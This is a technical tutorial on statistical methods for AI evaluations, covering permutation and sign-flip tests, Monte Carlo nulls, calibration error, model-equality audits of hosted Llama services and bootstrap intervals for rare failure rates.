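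But the scenarios come in four families of two, and flipping whole families gives a different answer. The family sums are 7, 5, 3 and 0, which allow only 16 sign patterns. The total reaches 15 only when the first three sums are positive, and the sign of the fourth doesn't matter because it is 0. Two patterns meet this condition, so the one-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, and the two-sided p-value is 0.25.

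The p-value of 0.016 is valid for the null hypothesis that the two versions behave identically on these eight scenarios. If they do, and the model generates each answer independently, either set of five answers to a scenario is equally likely to belong to the new version. The labels can therefore be swapped separately in each scenario, even if two scenarios share a theme. A rejection shows that the versions behave differently on at least some of the eight.

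The p-value of 0.125 is right for a claim about new themes. The null hypothesis for that claim allows the new version to be worse on some themes and better on others, as long as neither direction is more common or larger overall. Differences within a family resemble each other, so the test has to flip their signs together. An evaluator deciding whether to release the new version usually cares about themes beyond the four in the test, so they should use 0.125.

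With four families, this test cannot reach the 5% level, because even the most extreme of the 16 patterns has a one-sided p-value of 1/16, or 6.25%. Reaching 5% takes at least five families in a one-sided test and at least six in a two-sided test. The textbook formula gave a one-sided p-value of 4.3% for the same four family averages, but it assumes that they come from a normal distribution, and four data points are too few to confirm that.

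If the claim covers only these eight scenarios, the evaluator could also shuffle the individual answers, randomly splitting each scenario's ten answers into two sets of five. This adds little to flipping the sign of the scenario's difference when one answer is much more severe than the rest. In the scenario where the new version's severities were 2, 7, 1, 3 and 2 and the old version's were 1, 2, 0, 3 and 2, whichever set receives the 7 has the higher maximum. The maximums differ by 4 in five-sixths of the splits and by 5 in the rest, with either sign equally likely. Flipping the sign of the observed difference gives 4 or −4, which is nearly the same.

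Neither p-value accounts for variation between training runs, because each version is a single trained model. Riezler and Hagmann show that this variation can matter, using a translation system fine-tuned on human feedback. With three random seeds per method, training on marked errors beat the baseline on very long sentences with a p-value of 0.0003. When they also varied the learning rate and other training settings, training 768 models per fine-tuning method, none of the differences between methods was significant. They used a statistical model rather than shuffling, but shuffling the outputs of one pair of models would also have missed this variation.

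### Random shuffles and the "plus one"

There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to deal 100 answers into groups of 20 and 80, so the evaluator can only try a random selection. If b of m random shuffles give a metric at least as high as the real value, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

If 49 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, p is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.05. The added ones count the real arrangement of labels, which is also a possible outcome under the null hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the real value is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 values from the real arrangement and the m shuffles. It is the highest with probability 1/(m + 1), so a p-value of zero would be wrong. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact.

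Many people use b/m instead, treating the p-value as a quantity to estimate. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this raises the false-alarm rate. For a test at level α, it becomes

(⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1)

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. At the 5% level the rate is 5.1% with 1,000 shuffles, 5.9% with 100 and 9.5% with 20.

An extra tenth of a percentage point is harmless in a single test, but not in thousands. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have b = 0 and a reported p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for the number of tests can remove. An interpretability researcher who tests every component of a large network has the same problem.

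The mistake is still common in language processing. Riezler and Hagmann's teaching slides divide by the number of shuffles without adding one, and so does the random version of the paired test in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022).

The formula keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the nominal level for any number of shuffles. It is slightly conservative when random shuffles can repeat, because one of them may reproduce the real arrangement. Using few shuffles mainly reduces the test's power. With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so the test rejects at the 5% level only if no shuffle reaches the real value.

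Because the shuffles are random, the p-value varies from run to run. If p is the value that all possible shuffles would give, the standard error of an estimate from m random shuffles is approximately √(p(1 − p)/m).

| Random shuffles | Standard error at p = 0.05 | Range for about 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.007 | 0.036 to 0.064 |
| 9,999 | 0.002 | 0.046 to 0.054 |

Because the shuffles are random, two evaluators with the same data and 999 shuffles each can disagree about whether a borderline result is significant. Using 9,999 shuffles makes this less likely and takes little extra time if the metric is quick to recalculate, since the model doesn't have to answer anything again. The evaluator should choose the number of shuffles and the random seed in advance, because trying new seeds until the p-value falls below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate.

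Some paired tests need no random shuffles, even with thousands of items. Zmigrod and colleagues' method works when every item contributes a whole number to a total, such as the number of correct answers. It adds one item at a time and counts how many sign patterns lead to each total. In the severity example, the first difference gives totals of 4 and −4, with one pattern each. After the next two differences, which are both 3, there are eight patterns but only six totals, because two patterns lead to 4 and two to −4. After all eight differences, the 256 patterns lead to only 18 different totals.

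Each extra item doubles the number of patterns, but the number of possible totals grows far more slowly. In simulations, adding items one at a time was faster than 20,000 random shuffles for up to about 8,000 sentences. A quicker version repeatedly splits the items into halves, counts the totals for each half and combines the counts with the fast Fourier transform. For 10,000 sentences it took about 0.1 seconds, a tenth of the time needed for 20,000 random shuffles. The method also works for metrics that combine a few totals, such as the F1 score for classifiers. It works for an average of whole-number differences in worst-of-five severity, but not for a median or percentile over all scenarios.

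### Equal averages do not make labels exchangeable

The guarantee holds for the null hypothesis that the labels make no difference at all, which in a comparison of two groups means that both have the same distribution. Evaluators often want to test something narrower, such as whether the averages are the same, and the test can then produce far too many false positives.

Suppose the Welsh and English answers have the same true average severity, but severity has a standard deviation of 3 in Welsh and 1 in English. With 20 Welsh and 80 English answers, the true variance of the difference between the two averages is

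3²/20 + 1²/80 = 0.4625

which is a standard deviation of 0.68. Shuffling mixes the two languages, so both shuffled groups have roughly the variance of the pool, (20 × 9 + 80 × 1)/100 = 2.6. The shuffled differences therefore have a variance of

2.6/20 + 2.6/80 = 0.1625

or a standard deviation of only 0.40. The test rejects when the difference is more than about 1.96 × 0.40 = 0.79 in either direction. But 0.79 is only 1.16 true standard deviations, and by the normal approximation the difference exceeds it about 25% of the time. The nominal level is 5%.

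It is correct to reject equal distributions here because the Welsh answers are more variable, but it is an error to report that they are more severe on average. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, warn that such a conclusion can even get the direction of the difference wrong. If Welsh answers are very slightly milder on average, they will still test as significantly more severe about 12% of the time.

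If the larger group is the more variable one, the test rejects too rarely. With a standard deviation of 3 in English and 1 in Welsh, the shuffled differences vary more than the real ones, so the test rejects only about 0.1% of the time and would miss many real differences. With 50 answers in each language, the shuffled and real differences both have a variance of 0.20. Equal group sizes therefore prevent the problem for averages in large samples, and an evaluator who is still planning the test can choose them.

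For data that already exist, the repair is to divide the difference by its standard error:

t = (average₁ − average₂)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ their sizes. The evaluator recalculates the whole ratio after each shuffle, including the standard error. In the example, the standard error is about 0.68 for the real difference and about 0.40 for the shuffled differences. Dividing each difference by its standard error gives both a standard deviation of about 1, so the shuffled values are a fair comparison again. A difference of 0.8 has a p-value of about 5% without this division and 24% with it.

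Chung and Romano prove that in large samples this brings the false-alarm rate to the nominal level even if the distributions differ. If the distributions are the same, the guarantee still holds at any sample size, because the ratio is just another metric. Ritzwoller and colleagues tried the repair on earnings records from 50,742 American workers, adjusted so that men and women had the same average earnings. In repeated samples of 100 people, the plain test of averages rejected too often, while the repaired test stayed close to 5%.

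Equal group sizes don't make the permutation test valid for every metric. The precision of a median depends on how densely the values cluster around it, and shuffling replaces each group's density with a mixture of the two. Chung and Romano simulated two differently shaped distributions with the same median. A plain permutation test of the medians at the 5% level rejected 9.9% of the time with five values per group and 22.6% with 401. The repaired test rejected 7.7% and 5.7% of the time, so it also works for medians, though it still rejects somewhat too often in small samples.

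Sign flips have a similar weakness. They are exact if a difference of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative. This is always true if the two versions behave identically, but it may not be if only their averages are the same. Suppose the new version's worst answer is 1 point milder on 90% of scenarios and 9 points more severe on the other 10%, so the average difference is zero. In a test with eight scenarios, there is a 43% chance that all eight come from the milder 90%, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/256, or 0.8%. The test would wrongly show the new version to be safer at least 43% of the time. This error shrinks as the number of scenarios grows, but safety tests are often meant to catch rare, severe failures like these, and many have few scenarios.

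Shuffling the pairing tests whether two measurements are independent, which is a stricter condition than zero correlation. Suppose a detector's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with deceptiveness ratings in half of the conversations and −0.9 in the other half, so that the overall correlation is zero. If the scores and ratings in each half follow a normal distribution, the measured correlation has 2.62 times the variance of the shuffled correlations, and a two-sided shuffling test at the 5% level rejects zero correlation about 23% of the time in large samples.

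*A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020) simulated such mixtures for a correlation between ranks. False alarms became more frequent as the hidden relationship became stronger, and larger samples didn't help. For some other distributions the test rejected too rarely, in one case between 3.6% and 3.8% of the time at every sample size from 10 to 200. Dividing the correlation by an estimate of its standard error, again recalculated after each shuffle, raised that rate to between 4.8% and 5.0%.

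These repairs require a metric that behaves like an average in large samples and has a standard error that the evaluator can estimate. The average of many worst-of-five differences meets both conditions, but the severity of the worst answer in a group does not. With that metric, shuffling can test whether two groups have the same distribution of severity, but it cannot isolate a difference in their true maxima.

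## Simulating the null distribution from a model, a control or a randomised system

Some null hypotheses can't be tested by shuffling the data. One example is the hypothesis that a detector's probabilities are accurate, so that 30% of the responses it rates as 30% likely to be deceptive are deceptive. Shuffling the labels would instead test whether the probabilities are related to deception at all. To test their accuracy, the evaluator can use a *Monte Carlo test*, which involves simulating datasets in which the hypothesis is true and computing the metric on each one.

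1. Write a generator that produces a complete dataset, with the same size and structure as the real one, in which the null hypothesis is true.
2. Run the whole metric on the simulated dataset, including any filtering or tuning that the real data went through.
3. Repeat both steps several hundred or several thousand times with fresh random numbers.
4. Rank the real value among the simulated ones and calculate the p-value with the same "plus one" formula as for random shuffles.

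Like random shuffling, simulating from a generator works for any metric and any number of repeats, but only if the generator is right. A generator reproduces only what the evaluator put into it, so it can miss awkward features of the real data that shuffling would keep, such as a few very severe answers.

### A probability model

*Expected calibration error* measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the truth. To compute it, we sort items into bins by predicted probability, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual share of positive items, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. We might expect a perfect detector to score zero.

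A perfectly calibrated detector's expected calibration error averages more than zero on a finite sample, because the metric ignores the sign of the gap between the predicted and observed rates in each bin, so random errors in different bins cannot cancel out. If a bin contains 20 items that each have a 45% chance of being positive, the measured gap averages 0.088 even though the prediction is exactly right. With 200 items spread evenly over ten bins, the detector's expected calibration error is about 0.07. With 20,000 items, it is about 0.007.

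*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) simulated this chance value for Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of words. The researchers asked Jev whether other models' outputs showed failures such as deception or flattery of the user, and compared its answers with existing labels. The null hypothesis completely specifies how labels are generated, because each item is positive with exactly the probability that Jev assigned to it. The researchers therefore kept Jev's probabilities fixed, drew 1,000 sets of labels from them, and recalculated the error for each set.

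The data came in 48 files, each with one benchmark's items for one tested model. The median calibration error was 0.150, compared with 0.069 under the null hypothesis. The error exceeded the null distribution's 95th percentile in 36 files, compared with the two or three expected by chance. For the 31 benchmarks in the main analysis, the median error was 0.168, compared with 0.074 under the null, and 24 benchmarks exceeded the 95th percentile. Jev is therefore miscalibrated on most benchmarks, but an error of 0.08 in a file of typical size would not be evidence of miscalibration.

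Sampling noise adds most to the measured gap when there is no true gap, and adds less as the true gap grows, so the chance value can't simply be subtracted from the measured error. For example, if the detector predicts 45% for 20 items whose true rate is 60%, the measured gap averages 0.159, only slightly more than the true gap of 0.15. Guo and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute about half of the measured error to small samples.

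When the researchers pooled all the files, the error fell to 0.035, because Jev's average probability was too high in some files and too low in others, and these errors cancelled. Within individual files, the average differed from the actual share of failures by a median of 12.5 points. The simulation also draws every label independently, although some benchmarks contain several items built from one source. If the labels of such items are correlated, the true null distribution is wider and fewer than 36 files stand out.

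### A reference system that the evaluator can sample

A working system can sometimes produce data from a null distribution that nobody can write down. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this approach to check whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama language models were serving the models Meta had published. A company can compress a model to cut costs, or add a hidden watermark to its text, without telling customers.

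The null hypothesis is that the service gives each possible answer to a prompt with the same probability as the published model. There are too many possible answers to list their probabilities, since 25 prompts with answers of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) allow about 5 × 10²⁵⁶ combinations. But the evaluator can generate as many answers from the published model as the budget allows.

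The metric compares answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" match in three positions. The distance between the two systems is

average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two

The distance between the two sets of answers is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy. If both sets come from the same source, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, so the distance is close to zero.

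Two different systems can have a distance of zero. If one system writes "red car" half the time and "blue bike" the other half, and the other does the same with "red bike" and "blue car", they never give the same answer. The distance is still zero because each word is equally common at each position in both systems.

Gao and colleagues built the null distribution by drawing two samples from the published model, calculating the distance between them, and repeating this 1,000 times. The alternative is to pool the real answers from the service and the published model and shuffle them. Simulation needs many more answers from the published model. They collected 15,000 per prompt at full numerical precision, but could reuse one simulated null distribution for every comparison with the same model, prompts and sample size. Shuffling needs no extra answers, but they warned that it might have less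 power. When they tried it on two models, the power was similar, but they used only 100 shuffles per test and 20 simulated audits per setting, so they could have missed a small loss.

They measured power by testing known alterations. The model had to continue 25 extracts from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per extract from each system. At the 5% level, the test had a median power of 77.4% across compressed and watermarked versions. The median hides large differences between models:

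| Model | Watermark | 4-bit compression | 8-bit compression | No alteration (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |

For Llama-3.1 8B, the test detected 8-bit compression hardly more often than it raised a false alarm. Detection also depends heavily on the metric. On similar prompts, a distance based only on whether two answers were identical detected watermarks and compression at most 5% of the time, because long answers almost never match exactly.

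In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 services, each a company's version of one of four Llama models. They tested at the 1% level and flagged 11: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. These results describe the services as they were then, since a company can change its system at any time.

The researchers divided the 1% significance level by three to correct for testing the smaller models on three sets of prompts, but they report no correction for testing 31 services. This hardly affects the overall finding, because if all 31 services had been faithful and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, they would have produced 0.3 false alarms on average, and chance cannot explain 11. The missing correction matters more for the results on individual companies, because the chance of at least one false alarm among 31 independent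 tests is 27%.

A further safeguard was to repeat each test on ten samples and flag a service only if at least half of the tests rejected. Eight of the 11 services failed every time. The most doubtful result is for Amazon's Llama-3 70B. It passes in the results for separate prompt sets, with rejections in 32% of tests, but fails in the combined results, with rejections in 58%. Both figures come from the Wikipedia prompts alone, and the combined results use a stricter significance level, which should have lowered the rejection rate.

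The printed algorithm leaves out the "plus one", so it can return a p-value of zero. With 1,000 simulations and a significance level of one third of 1%, the omission raises the false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 0.4%, which makes no practical difference here.

A comparison like this is reliable only to the extent that the reference matches the service in everything except the property under test. The standard prompt format for Llama-3.1 inserted the current date, but the researchers could tell from the prompt lengths the services reported that the services left it out. They changed their own format to match. Otherwise, they would have compared answers to slightly different prompts and might have flagged faithful services.

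They also had to decide which version of the published model counts as the original, because companies commonly run models at half precision. They flagged a service only if it differed significantly from both the full-precision and the half-precision version. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the nominal level whichever version is the right reference, but it somewhat reduces the test's power.

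A flagged service differs from the original model but is not necessarily worse. Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B solved 68% of a set of programming tasks and Perplexity's solved 6%, compared with 67% for the full-precision original.

### A network with its learning removed

Interpretability researchers often look for signs that a network has learned some concept. A natural control is a network that has learned nothing. *Dead salmon* is now a nickname for a positive finding on such a control, after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

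*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal activations over each sentence. Some of the main patterns in these activations were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations, as it did for the salmon.

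The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and it did better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on. This finding is harder to dismiss than the first because it need not be a statistical accident. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "awful" and which with "wonderful". The activations do contain information about the label, but it comes from the text, and the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

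The null distribution for a claim about what a network has learned should therefore come from networks with random weights, not from coin-flipping. Each simulated value is the accuracy of a new probe trained on the same architecture with fresh random weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe on the trained network reaches 85%, while probes on 20 random networks average 70% and never exceed 74%. The p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. The trained network's advantage is 15 points over the random networks' average, compared with 35 points over coin-flipping. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that such a test removes some false discoveries from standard probing analyses and substantially shrinks the remaining effects.

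Even so, beating random weights is a low bar. Nobody believes that a trained network is a random one, and training changes almost everything about it, including how well it separates topics, styles and grammatical forms. A probe for deception could beat every random network merely by recognising the topics that people tend to lie about. Shi and colleagues' random circuits, from the section on null hypotheses, are more demanding because they come from the trained network itself. Other generators also keep more of the trained system:

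| What the generator does | What stays the same | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Randomises all the weights | The architecture and the inputs | Training contributed to the result |
| Randomises the weights of one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | What this block learned contributed |
| Uses a partly trained copy | The architecture and the early training | Later training contributed |
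| Rotates the activations at random | All distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons or directions |
| Shuffles the labels | The trained network and the inputs | The activations carry information about the labels |

The last of these is strict about the network but not about the claim, since even a random BERT would pass it. A generator must also be able to change the metric. Rotating the activations does not change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because retraining the probe undoes the rotation. Every simulated value would equal the real one, and the p-value would be 1 whatever the network had learned.

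Several of these controls take little compute because they need no retraining and at most one run of the inputs through the network. None of the controls can show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour, and two incompatible explanations can both pass a test against the same null hypothesis.

### Copies of a trained model without retraining

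Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a much stricter generator for a different question, whether one model with public weights derives from another. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. To simulate it, the researchers produce equally likely versions of one trained model by reordering its parts, because retraining the model thousands of times would be too expensive.

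Each hidden layer of a network contains thousands of units. Swapping unit 17 and unit 902, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Under two conditions, the swapped model is also just as likely a result of training as the original:

- The random starting weights favour no position, so every order of the units is equally likely at the start.
- The training algorithm treats all positions alike. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same final model in that order.

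The common training algorithms meet the second condition. An algorithm that gave each unit a learning rate based on its position would not.

If the second model is independent of the first, it is no more likely to match the first model's actual order of units than any other order. Its similarity to the real first model is therefore equally likely to have any rank among its similarities to the reordered copies, which makes the p-value exact without a large-sample approximation. The proof holds for any similarity metric, any training data and any method of training the second model. The copies keep everything the first model learned and differ only in the order of their units, so this null hypothesis avoids the weakness of fully random weights.

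If the second model is a fine-tuned version of the first, its units keep the same order, so unit 17 in one still resembles unit 17 in the other. Reordering the units removes this resemblance.

With T copies, the smallest valid p-value is 1/(T + 1), so a p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion comparisons. (The algorithm as printed returns 0 instead of this minimum, although the accompanying theorem gives it correctly.) Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit by choosing a metric with a known null distribution. They pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once, and measure how well the pairs preserve the original order. Under the null hypothesis, the pairing is a random ordering, and a standard formula for rank correlations gives the p-value.

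In tests of all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens.

The test treats only the starting weights as random, so two models are "independent" if they started from separate random weights, even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs. If someone reorders a model's units after fine-tuning to hide its origin, the false-alarm rate remains correct, but the test will probably miss the relationship.

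The researchers therefore devised a second test that matches up the units before comparing the models, so that it still works if the units have been reordered. Its p-values are not exact, but for 141 unrelated pairs they were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be under a true null hypothesis. This is useful evidence that a nominal 5% false positive rate is about 5% in practice, although the pairs share models and so provide less information than 141 separate ones. There are too few pairs to confirm very small p-values, since even a perfect test would be expected to give only 0.14 results below 0.001.

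### An example of a wrong simulator

A generator with one unrealistic assumption can make an ordinary result look very unlikely. Suppose an evaluator wants to use one model to check another's work and worries that they make the same mistakes. Model A is right on 80% of 1,000 test items and model B on 70%. They agree on 68% of the items, meaning that both are right or both are wrong.

The simplest generator gives A an 80% chance and B a 70% chance of answering each item correctly, independently of each other. Both are then right on 56% of items and both wrong on 6%, so the expected agreement is 62%. The standard error on 1,000 items is 1.53 points, which puts the observed agreement 3.9 standard errors above chance. The evaluator would report strong evidence that the models share mistakes.

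But suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and the models are completely independent within each half:

| Items | A right | B right | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Hard half | 65% | 50% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 50% |
| All items | 80% | 70% | 59% | 9% | 68% |

Difficulty alone accounts for the 68%, yet a test at the 5% level with the simple generator would reject independence more than 99% of the time. A larger test set would make this false rejection even more likely, because the simulated agreement stays centred on 62%. In general, the simple generator underestimates agreement by twice the covariance between the two models' chances of success across items. Here A's chances lie 15 points above or below its average and B's lie 20 points above or below, so the error is 2 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.06.

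Shuffling B's right and wrong marks across all 1,000 items would not have prevented the mistake, because it also gives an average agreement of 62%. Shuffling them separately within the easy and hard halves gives 68%.

Real items have more than two levels of difficulty, which an evaluator could estimate from other models' scores. The more finely the generator allows for difficulty, the more agreement it predicts. If it used each model's exact chance of success on each item, it would predict all the agreement, because two models that answer separately are independent once those chances are fixed. No data could then reject the null hypothesis. The evaluator therefore has to decide which shared causes of failure are uninteresting. Difficulty common to all models probably belongs in the generator, but a mistake that both models learned from the same training data does not.

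Comparing the simulated data with the real data on features other than the metric can reveal a poor generator. The simple generator implies that A does equally well on items that most other models miss and on items that they get right. A quick count would have shown this to be false.

### Unknown numbers in the generator

Even a generator of the right form usually needs parameter values that nobody knows. Suppose an old version of a model gave 2 severe answers out of 200, and the new version gives 6 out of 200. An evaluator who assumes the old version's true rate is 1% will find 6 or more severe answers in 1.6% of simulations and conclude that the new version is worse. But 2 out of 200 is weak evidence that the rate is 1%, and if it is actually 2%, 6 or more severe answers will occur in 21% of batches of 200.

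A better generator simulates both versions with the same rate and counts how often the new one has at least four more severe answers than the old one. The p-value still depends on the rate:

| Shared rate of severe answers | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 21% |

The simplest solution is to use the best estimate of the rate, which is 2% (8 severe answers out of 400). This is reasonable when there is enough data to estimate the rate precisely, or when the p-value hardly changes over the range of plausible rates, but neither is true here.

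The econometrician Jean-Marie Dufour proposed a safer method in 2006, the *maximised Monte Carlo test*. The evaluator calculates the p-value for every rate that the null hypothesis allows and reports the highest. The true rate is among them, so the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the nominal level, apart from any error in finding the maximum. Taking the highest p-value reduces the test's power. In this example the highest is about 36%, at a rate of 50%, which is not credible for a model that gave 8 severe answers in 400.

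An evaluator can exclude such values by searching only a 99% confidence interval for the rate, here about 0.6% to 4.6%, and adding one percentage point to the result in case the interval misses the true rate. The p-value is then about 21%. Gao and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem because they did not know whether a faithful service would run at full or half precision. Requiring the p-values for both precisions to be below the significance level is the same as using the higher one.

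It is often easier to choose a test that doesn't need the unknown number. Shuffling the 400 answers between the two versions keeps the total number of severe answers at 8, whatever the true rate is, and gives a p-value of 14%.

Plugging in an estimate can also make a test too cautious. Suppose all the items in the agreement example are equally difficult, and the evaluator plugs the measured accuracies of 80% and 70% into the generator. The simulated agreement has a standard deviation of 1.53 points, partly because the simulated models' accuracies vary from one dataset to the next. The gap between the real agreement and the generator's prediction has a standard deviation of only 1.16 points, because the prediction moves with the measured accuracies. A one-sided test with a nominal level of 5% therefore has a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, and it will miss some real dependence.

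The solution is to treat the estimation as part of the metric. For each dataset, real or simulated, the evaluator calculates the agreement expected from that dataset's own accuracies and subtracts it from the actual agreement. The real and simulated differences then both vary by about 1.16 points. The evaluator also refits to each simulated dataset anything else that was first fitted to the real data, such as a detector's cutoff or the average used to rescale severity scores.

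## Bootstrapping the metric, and when the bootstrap fails

Shuffling and simulation show what values a metric takes when there is no real effect. An evaluator also wants to know how far the measured value might be from the true one, but repeating the whole evaluation many times is usually impractical. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, instead treats the observed data as a stand-in for the population. The evaluator draws new datasets from the observed one and measures how much the metric varies among them.

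### An interval around the metric

1. Choose the resampling unit and count the units in the data, n.
2. Draw n units at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some units will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Recalculate the metric from scratch on the drawn units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% percentile interval.

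The standard deviation of the bootstrap results also estimates the metric's standard error. The bootstrap is popular for custom metrics because it doesn't require a formula for how the metric varies.

In the severity example, the metric is 1.875, the average of eight differences in worst-of-five severity. Redrawing the eight scenarios as if they were independent gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. For a claim about new themes, the evaluator should redraw whole families, so that a family drawn twice contributes both of its scenarios twice. The differences in families A to D add up to 7, 5, 3 and 0, so a draw of B, B, D and A gives (5 + 5 + 0 + 7)/8 = 2.125.

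There are only 4⁴ = 256 equally likely ways to draw four families, so we can list them all instead of sampling. The 95% interval, 0.625 to 3.0, excludes zero, which makes the evidence that the new version is worse look clearer than it did with the earlier methods. The textbook interval for the same four families was −0.50 to 4.25, which includes zero, and flipping their signs gave a one-sided p-value of 12.5%.

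The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. Resampling treats the four observed families as the whole population, which makes the estimated standard error 13% too small (a factor of √(3/4)). The percentile method also doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only four values, which the textbook method handles by raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.18. With 40 families, both problems would nearly disappear, because the standard error would be only about 1% too small and the textbook multiplier would be 2.02. With a handful of clusters, the textbook interval on cluster averages or a sign-flipping test is safer. More resamples don't help, because they only reduce the random error in the simulation.

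### A test needs data without the effect

The bootstrap can also produce a p-value, but not directly from these resamples, because they are centred on the observed result rather than the value expected under the null hypothesis.

One mistake is to use the share of resamples at or above the observed value as a p-value. In the severity example, 144 of the 256 resamples give at least 1.875, so the p-value would be 56%. This share is usually near one half however large the effect is, so the test almost never rejects the null hypothesis.

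A more tempting mistake is to use the share of resamples at or below zero as the p-value. Only one of the 256 possible resamples falls there, the one that picks family D four times, so the evaluator would report a p-value of 1/256, or 0.4%. That is about 30 times smaller than the p-value from sign-flipping. The shortcut is roughly right for an average over many independent units, because the resamples are then spread symmetrically around the observed value.

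In 1991, Peter Hall and Susan Wilson published two guidelines for bootstrap tests. The first is to resample in a way that reflects the null hypothesis, even if the real data don't. For an average, this means subtracting the observed average from every value before resampling. The family averages of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0 become 1.625, 0.625, −0.375 and −1.875, which average zero.

Centring is not enough with only four families. The highest average any draw can produce is 1.625, so no draw reaches the observed 1.875 and the p-value is zero. Hall and Wilson's second guideline is to divide the metric by its standard error, recalculated in each resample. The observed ratio is 1.875/0.75, or about 2.5. Of the 256 draws from the centred values, 16 have a ratio at least that large, so the p-value is 6.25%. Two of those 16 consist of a single family drawn four times, which makes the standard error zero;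 counting them is the cautious choice. The result lies between the 4.3% from the textbook formula and the 12.5% from sign-flipping. No method can do much better with four families.

How to impose the null hypothesis depends on what it is:

- To test whether two groups have the same average, shift both groups to a common average and redraw within each. Each group keeps its own spread, so unlike plain shuffling, this works even if one group is more variable.
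- To test whether two measurements are unrelated, draw the values of each separately, which breaks the link between them.
- To test whether two failure rates are equal, draw both sets of answers from one pool. Shifting doesn't work because it would turn zeros and ones into impossible values such as 0.3 of a failure.

For other metrics, it may be unclear how to alter the data. The evaluator can instead centre the results, by subtracting the observed value from each resampled value and comparing these differences with the observed value minus the null value. This assumes that the metric varies about as much under the null hypothesis as it does around the observed value, which is often false near the end of a scale. Shuffling is better when it can express the null hypothesis, because its false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size.

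### Rare failures and small samples

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 30 independent prompts. Every resample consists of 30 harmless answers, so the bootstrap interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. The normal approximation gives the same interval, because its standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), is zero when the observed failure rate s is zero.

The data are compatible with a much higher rate. If the true rate were p, the probability of 30 harmless answers would be (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore 9.5%. With zero failures, this limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 10%.

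Safety tests often find no failures. If the true failure rate is 2%, a test with 30 prompts finds none about 55% of the time. The bootstrap interval then contains only zero, so the "95%" interval misses the true rate at least that often.

Several better intervals exist for a failure rate. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval excludes a rate only if a result as extreme as the observed one would be improbable at that rate. The Wilson interval contains every rate p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed rate. It uses the standard error at each candidate rate, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is zero. A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. The prior is updated with the data, and the interval holds 95% of the resulting probability. The version in the table uses a prior that treats all rates as equally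 plausible.

| 95% interval, two-sided | No failures in 30 | One failure in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 10.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 11.4% | 0.6% to 16.7% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 11.6% | 0.1% to 17.2% |
| Bayesian, equal prior plausibility | 0.1% to 11.2% | 0.8% to 16.7% |

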